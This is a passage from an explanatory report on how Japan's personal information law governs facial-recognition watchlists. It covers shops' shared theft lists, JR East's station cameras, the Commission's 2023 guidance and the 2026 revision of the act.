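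The boundary also affects how people get off a list. If an operator lists someone because they have been through criminal proceedings, and it later turns out that they did not commit the crime, the Commission expects the operator to delete the entry. Someone whom a shop merely suspects, like Ms Kato, never goes through proceedings that could clear her, so she has to persuade the shop that accused her.

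### How far a list may travel

The APPI sets no maximum size for a joint-use group. Under its wording, every bookshop in Japan could join one, as long as the announcement made clear who the members were. But the Commission reads a limit into the rule because face templates make people so easy to track. In its guidance, it says businesses may not readily share them nationwide or across a whole region, even within a single trade.

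Members should instead ask how likely a listed person is to commit the same kind of theft in the other shops. For organised theft, they should look at which goods the thieves take and where, then limit the group to the shops that need the data. The same applies to a chain that wants to use one list in all its branches. After Oboshi's talk in May 2023, JIPDEC published an answer to a question about the retailers' best example, one person stealing in bulk over a wide area. The answer repeated the rule against easy sharing across a region.

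Three bookshops in one district would easily pass this test, but the organisation's broader plan would often fail it. Being in the same trade is not enough, and a man who steals textbooks is not an obvious threat to the chemist next door. A gang that empties drugstores in one prefecture after another might justify a larger group, if the shops could show where it had been and what it took. A retailer could argue for such a group because the Commission calls a narrow one "appropriate" and does not use the wording it reserves for legal duties.

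Following a customer around a shop because of an alarm is a decision in Takagi's sense. Under his relevance test, a theft from a nearby bookshop is logically connected to guarding books, but a complaint about service is not. The Commission asks how likely a similar theft is, which comes close to this test. Under Takagi's theory, the lack of consent would not settle the matter.

By this standard, the Commission's answer is weakest on accuracy. It recommends, but does not require, that all members of a group apply the same written criteria and that operators check their lists regularly. Customers like Ms Kato have to discover any remaining mistakes themselves. In his 2025 slides, Takagi quotes the American report of 1973 on people whom an organisation has labelled as risks. The report says that they can in theory avoid harm by learning of the label and disputing it, but that this would probably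 be very difficult in practice when the organisation has a large stake in predicting what each customer will do.

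## JR East's station cameras and the Commission's guidance

Shops list people for thefts that usually never reach a court. In July 2021 the railway company JR East began using face identification to look for people convicted in court as well. Shortly before the Tokyo Olympics, it announced cameras that would search for suspicious people and objects by analysing behaviour and recognising faces. If a camera detected someone, a security centre would alert a nearby guard to go and speak to them.

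*特定法人の顔認証カメラに関する文書の一部開示決定に関する件* (2023) quotes the announcement. It is a decision by the Information Disclosure and Personal Information Protection Review Board, which examines appeals over access to official documents. It calls the operator only "a specified corporation" and leaves out many dates and numbers, but the events in it match those at JR East.

### Three groups of people

According to a newspaper report summarised in the decision, the system looked for:

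1. people who had committed serious crimes in the company's stations or elsewhere on its premises and had since left prison, including those on parole;
2. suspects wanted by the police;
3. people who behaved suspiciously, for instance by loitering.

JR East put the faces of former prisoners in a database and used networked cameras at major stations, electrical substations and other sites to check passers-by against it. The company did not publish how many cameras it used for this. Its announcement had not mentioned former prisoners. A note in the announcement said that *behaviour analysis* would not identify individual customers, which a hasty reader could easily take to apply to the face recognition as well.

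It is less clear how JR East learned that someone had left prison. The Citizens Liaison Committee Against Wiretap Law's *Open Letter to JR East* (2021) says that the police or prosecutors provided the faces of released prisoners and wanted suspects, but gives no source. To list former prisoners without their consent, the company needed an exception to the APPI's special protection of criminal records. If those prisoners had attacked passengers, it could reasonably argue that the exception for protecting life or property applied.

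JR East soon suspended its use of facial recognition to track ex-convicts. Ogawa (2021) reported the suspension on 22 September 2021 in *Japan JR East stations suspend to use facial recognition to track ex-convicts*. A company official said that society had not yet reached a consensus, according to Japan Today's *A private-sector company such as JR East should never be allowed*. The open letter, written in November, says that JR East was still looking for wanted suspects and suspicious people.

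That was an odd place to draw the line. A conviction is at least a fact that a court has established, whereas "suspicious" is a judgement by a guard or software.

### The railway and its critics

JR East had a serious safety argument. Passengers on a moving train cannot get away from an attacker, and the Commission later noted that stabbings on trains and in stations had increased demand for prevention. Software can pick out a known attacker whom a guard would miss in a crowd. The APPI does not require consent for collecting face images or computing templates, and the company had limited its list of former prisoners to people who had committed serious crimes on its own premises. It also said it had consulted the Commission's secretariat and was acting in accordance with the law.

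When protesters asked for details, JR East declined to answer, citing security reasons, according to *JR East refuses to respond to any protests from users*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a wanted man who knows where the cameras are can avoid them. Knowing how long the company keeps an entry, or how someone can challenge one, seems less likely to help him.

The protesters concentrate on such questions in their open letter, asking who decides that a person is suspicious and by what criteria. They argue that someone listed as suspicious would never learn why, could not defend their conduct and would stay on the list for life. They also ask whether the cameras would follow a listed person through the station, recording their movements as well as their face.

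The letter's other main complaint is about notice. The group asked how JR East had made its purpose known to more than ten million passengers, as the APPI requires. It cited news reports that the Commission had considered notice unnecessary for security cameras, and replied that ceiling cameras that compare every passenger with a list are surveillance cameras, and that a company trying to deter crime would put cameras where people can see them. JR East's July announcement, which the company could cite as notice, left out the category of people that caused the outcry.

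Hiroshi Miyashita, the privacy scholar who had opposed the retailers' plan, took a stricter position. Japan Today quotes him as saying that a private company "should never be allowed" to register and use the faces of former prisoners, an objection that better notice or accuracy would not resolve.

A search found no blog post, interview or press comment by Takagi on JR East's cameras, so it is unknown whether he would fault the company, the Commission's advice or the law. His general theory does not settle the matter either. JR East could argue that an attack in a station is relevant to guarding stations, and a critic could reply that a crime is no longer relevant if the offender has served their sentence, perhaps decades ago.

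### The consultation records

JR East's appeal to the Commission's advice made that advice important. On 21 October 2021 a member of one of the protesting groups requested every document the Commission held on the cameras. In December the Commission released parts of five sets of documents:

- the company's emails to the Commission's advice desk;
- the explanatory material it had supplied;
- emails between the Commission and the transport ministry;
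- a briefing paper for the Commission's own staff;
- prepared answers for a minister's press conference.

The requester complained that nearly everything important was missing, including all of the company's material. A protest article, *Personal Information Protection Commission puts companies ahead of our right to privacy*, followed in January 2022.

The Commission defended the deletions mainly by arguing that the company had supplied its material voluntarily on condition that it stay secret, that details of the cameras would help people evade them, and that other businesses might stop asking for advice if the Commission broke the company's trust. The last argument has some merit, since a regulator would rather hear about a risky system before a company switches it on.

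The requester replied that the Commission had considered the company's trust but not the passengers'. The requester also cited a 2020 resolution on face recognition by the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities. The resolution, which the Commission had supported, stressed that nobody should use the technology where less intrusive means would reasonably do. The deletions made it impossible to tell whether the Commission had applied this test to the railway.

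On 19 January 2023 the board found the Commission's decision unlawful and said it should be revoked. The notice to the requester had repeated the wording of the statutory exceptions without explaining why any passage fell under them. Without an explanation, a requester cannot argue effectively on appeal. The board did not rule on whether the public was entitled to the deleted passages, so the Commission could still withhold them if it gave proper reasons.

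In its defence, the Commission gave details of the consultation that were not in the documents. It said it had taken no minutes of its meeting with the company. It would have kept any notes for less than a year, and it had none when the request arrived. Its staff had discussed the case orally, using the briefing paper, without holding an internal meeting. A newspaper editorial had accused the Commission of allowing the use of information about former prisoners without detailed examination. These facts do not prove the accusation, but they leave the Commission with little evidence against it.

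The advice desk tells businesses with new technology what to watch for under the APPI, and consulting it is not the same as obtaining a licence. JR East announced only that it had consulted the secretariat. The open letter goes further, saying that JR East claimed to have the Commission's approval.

### The guidance of March 2023

In January 2022, while the dispute over the records continued, the Commission set up an expert panel on crime-prevention cameras. One member was Hiroaki Kikuchi, who had chaired the Osaka committee and lists the appointment in Kikuchi (2023), *防犯目的カメラ画像の利活用から見たCPSのプライバシー保護*. The panel met eight times, and the Commission published the result in March 2023 as its guidance on face identification cameras.

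The guidance is for private businesses that use face identification to prevent crime or find missing people in large places open to everyone, such as stations and airports. It also covers chains or groups of small premises that share face data on a comparable scale. It does not cover marketing, or cameras sharp enough for face identification that do not compute templates. It does not directly cover a city that runs its own trains, though the Commission suggests that such operators consult it too.

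Not all of the guidance is binding. It uses "must" for what the APPI already requires and "must endeavour" for what the APPI obliges operators to make an effort to do. Measures described as "desirable" are voluntary, but the Commission expects operators to take them as far as their size and circumstances allow. An operator that skips one should still be open enough about the system as a whole to win public understanding.

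The guidance supports the protesters' main point about notice. People cannot tell a facial recognition camera from an ordinary one, so an operator can hardly argue that the camera's purpose is obvious from the circumstances. The guidance includes a model sign for operators to put up.

The guidance has no closed list of people whom an operator may look for. The operator writes its own criteria for adding people, responding to alarms, and keeping and deleting entries, and the Commission wants those criteria to be transparent. If operators did this well, it would answer several of the open letter's questions. The Commission also warns that prejudice may affect who goes on a watchlist, but it does not adopt Miyashita's rule against listing former prisoners.

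The guidance discusses in two places whether an operator needs face identification at all. Its final chapter, on voluntary measures, advises businesses to define their goal, choose a suitable means, assess the effects beforehand, and check the results afterwards. Earlier, it describes alternatives such as patrols, sniffer dogs, bag searches, and software that detects a sudden run or an abandoned suitcase without identifying anyone, but adds that these are not always less intrusive. Face identification is harder to justify for JR East's third group, because a guard can respond to someone loitering without the company storing that person's face.

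So in this chapter the test that the Commission had supported internationally became a recommendation. Civil law makes it somewhat stronger. The Commission knew of no judgment on face identification cameras, so it drew on cases about ordinary ones. In 2009 the Tokyo District Court held that a camera violated residents' privacy by continually filming a private lane they had to use whenever they left home. In a 2010 case about cameras in a convenience store, the same court counted in the store's favour that customers could see the cameras, had been told about them and could shop elsewhere. In a 2015 case, the existence of other ways to achieve the operator's purpose counted against the operator.

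A railway would do well on some of these points, since it can put up signs and show that people have committed crimes in its stations. It would do badly on others because many passengers have no other way to get to work, as the Osaka committee stressed in 2014.

Tracking makes JR East's position harder to defend. In a case decided in 2017, the police had attached GPS devices to 19 vehicles without a warrant and followed them for about six and a half months. The Supreme Court held that this method necessarily records a person's movements continuously and comprehensively, and can therefore violate privacy. In 2001 the Tokyo District Court had accepted the police's number plate readers, but warned that a network of them all over the roads could amount to surveillance of the public. The Commission does not apply either ruling directly to face identification, but it says that comparing faces across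 many sites could reveal a person's route in considerable detail, and that this risk may influence a court.

The Commission then connects these cases to the APPI, saying that the factors judges consider should also inform two of the act's rules. These are the ban on improper acquisition and a newer ban on using personal information in ways that encourage unlawful or unjust acts. A violation of privacy under civil law does not automatically breach the act. But the Commission can use these rules to object to an unnecessary system even if its operator has published a purpose and kept to it.

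The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association commented on the draft in February 2023, in *犯罪予防や安全確保のためのカメラ画像利用に関する有識者検討会報告書（案）に関する意見*. It asked the panel to make clear that the passages on privacy rested on *established* case law, since the APPI does not mention that right. It also asked whether the guidance covered the use of camera images to improve face identification software and, if so, asked the panel to specify how long companies could keep images for that purpose. The final text did not add the word "established". Its statement of scope still excludes only commercial uses such as marketing, and that passage does not make clear whether the guidance covers a company training its software on passengers' faces.

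A search found no response by Takagi to the guidance.

### The revision of 2026

Parliament has since passed specific rules for face templates. The cabinet approved a bill to revise the APPI on 7 April 2026, and the upper house passed it on 10 July, according to the lawyer Watanabe (2026) in *個人情報保護法ニュースNo21 令和8年改正法成立 衆参附帯決議*. The government promulgated it a week later. Most of it will take effect within two years of promulgation, on a date the cabinet must set (Watanabe 2026, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*). Some provisions, including certain penalties, start on 17 January 2027. As of December 2026, the new rules on templates are law but not yet in force. In August, the Commission was still setting out what the cabinet order and its own rules would have to settle, in its draft overview, *政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026).

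The act creates a category called specified biometric personal information (特定生体個人情報), with three main consequences:

- A business must publish certain information about how it handles such data.
- It may not pass the data to others under the opt-out procedure, which otherwise lets businesses supply personal data without consent unless the person objects.
- People may demand that a business stop using the data even if it has done nothing unlawful.

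Biometric Update's *Japan introduces new rules on biometric data in APPI amendment bill* describes the first two. The government named the third in its official reasons for the bill, which the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) quotes.

If these rules had applied in 2021, JR East would have had a specific duty to disclose its use of face templates. That would have partly met the protesters' complaint about notice, though a disclosure on the company's website would do little for passengers who never read it. The ban on the opt-out procedure would not have affected a list that JR East kept for itself, and joint use between shops is a separate procedure.

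The right to stop use could help people whom a guard has wrongly listed as suspicious, since they would no longer have to prove that the company broke the law. But a man who had attacked passengers could make the same demand. How useful the right is against watchlists will depend on when operators may refuse in order to prevent crime.

The act also introduces administrative fines, which PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) lists among its main changes. The official reasons tie the fines to cases in which a business has gained financially from unlawful handling. A company that sells face data illegally is an obvious target, but the fines may not apply to a railway that keeps an unlawful watchlist for security, because it may have earned nothing from the list.

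### Takagi and the revision

Takagi took part in the review that led to the act. His January 2025 slides mention two submissions to the Commission. In the first, in June 2024, he criticised the existing law for over-regulating the use of data and generative AI. In the second, in November, he answered questions the Commission had published in October about the law's basic premises, arguing that data protection is about sound decisions. According to the February 2025 report *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて*, the Commission's secretariat consulted 11 experts that autumn, including Takagi and his former colleagues on the Osaka committee, Ishii and Suzuki.

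The secretariat asked those it consulted to consider four kinds of risk to individuals. A business might assess people and treat them differently as a result, contact them directly, expose what they want to keep secret, or deprive them of control over their data. Takagi's theory centres on the first risk, and he rejects preventing the last as a purpose of the law. Most of those consulted thought all four mattered and called for a balance, according to the secretariat's summary of the hearings of December 2024.

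The act comes closest to Takagi's position in its rules on statistics, which let businesses acquire and share personal data for statistical purposes without consent. According to Watanabe's newsletter on the parliamentary debate, this was the most disputed part of the bill because it covers medical histories with names and addresses. Whether it satisfies Takagi depends on how firmly the new rules prevent such data from being used in decisions about individuals.

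His objection to consent as the general rule for passing on data has had less success, since the act keeps that rule and only adds exceptions. The fines and the changes to the Commission's power to issue orders fit his wish for an active regulator.

The changes that Watanabe lists do not include the requirement Takagi most wanted, that data be relevant to the decision for which a business uses them. The new right to stop the use of face templates also differs from the right he proposed, which would apply to any decision based on irrelevant data. Because the new right depends on the kind of data, a customer could use it against a shop that holds her face template, but not against a lender that judges her credit by her taste in music.
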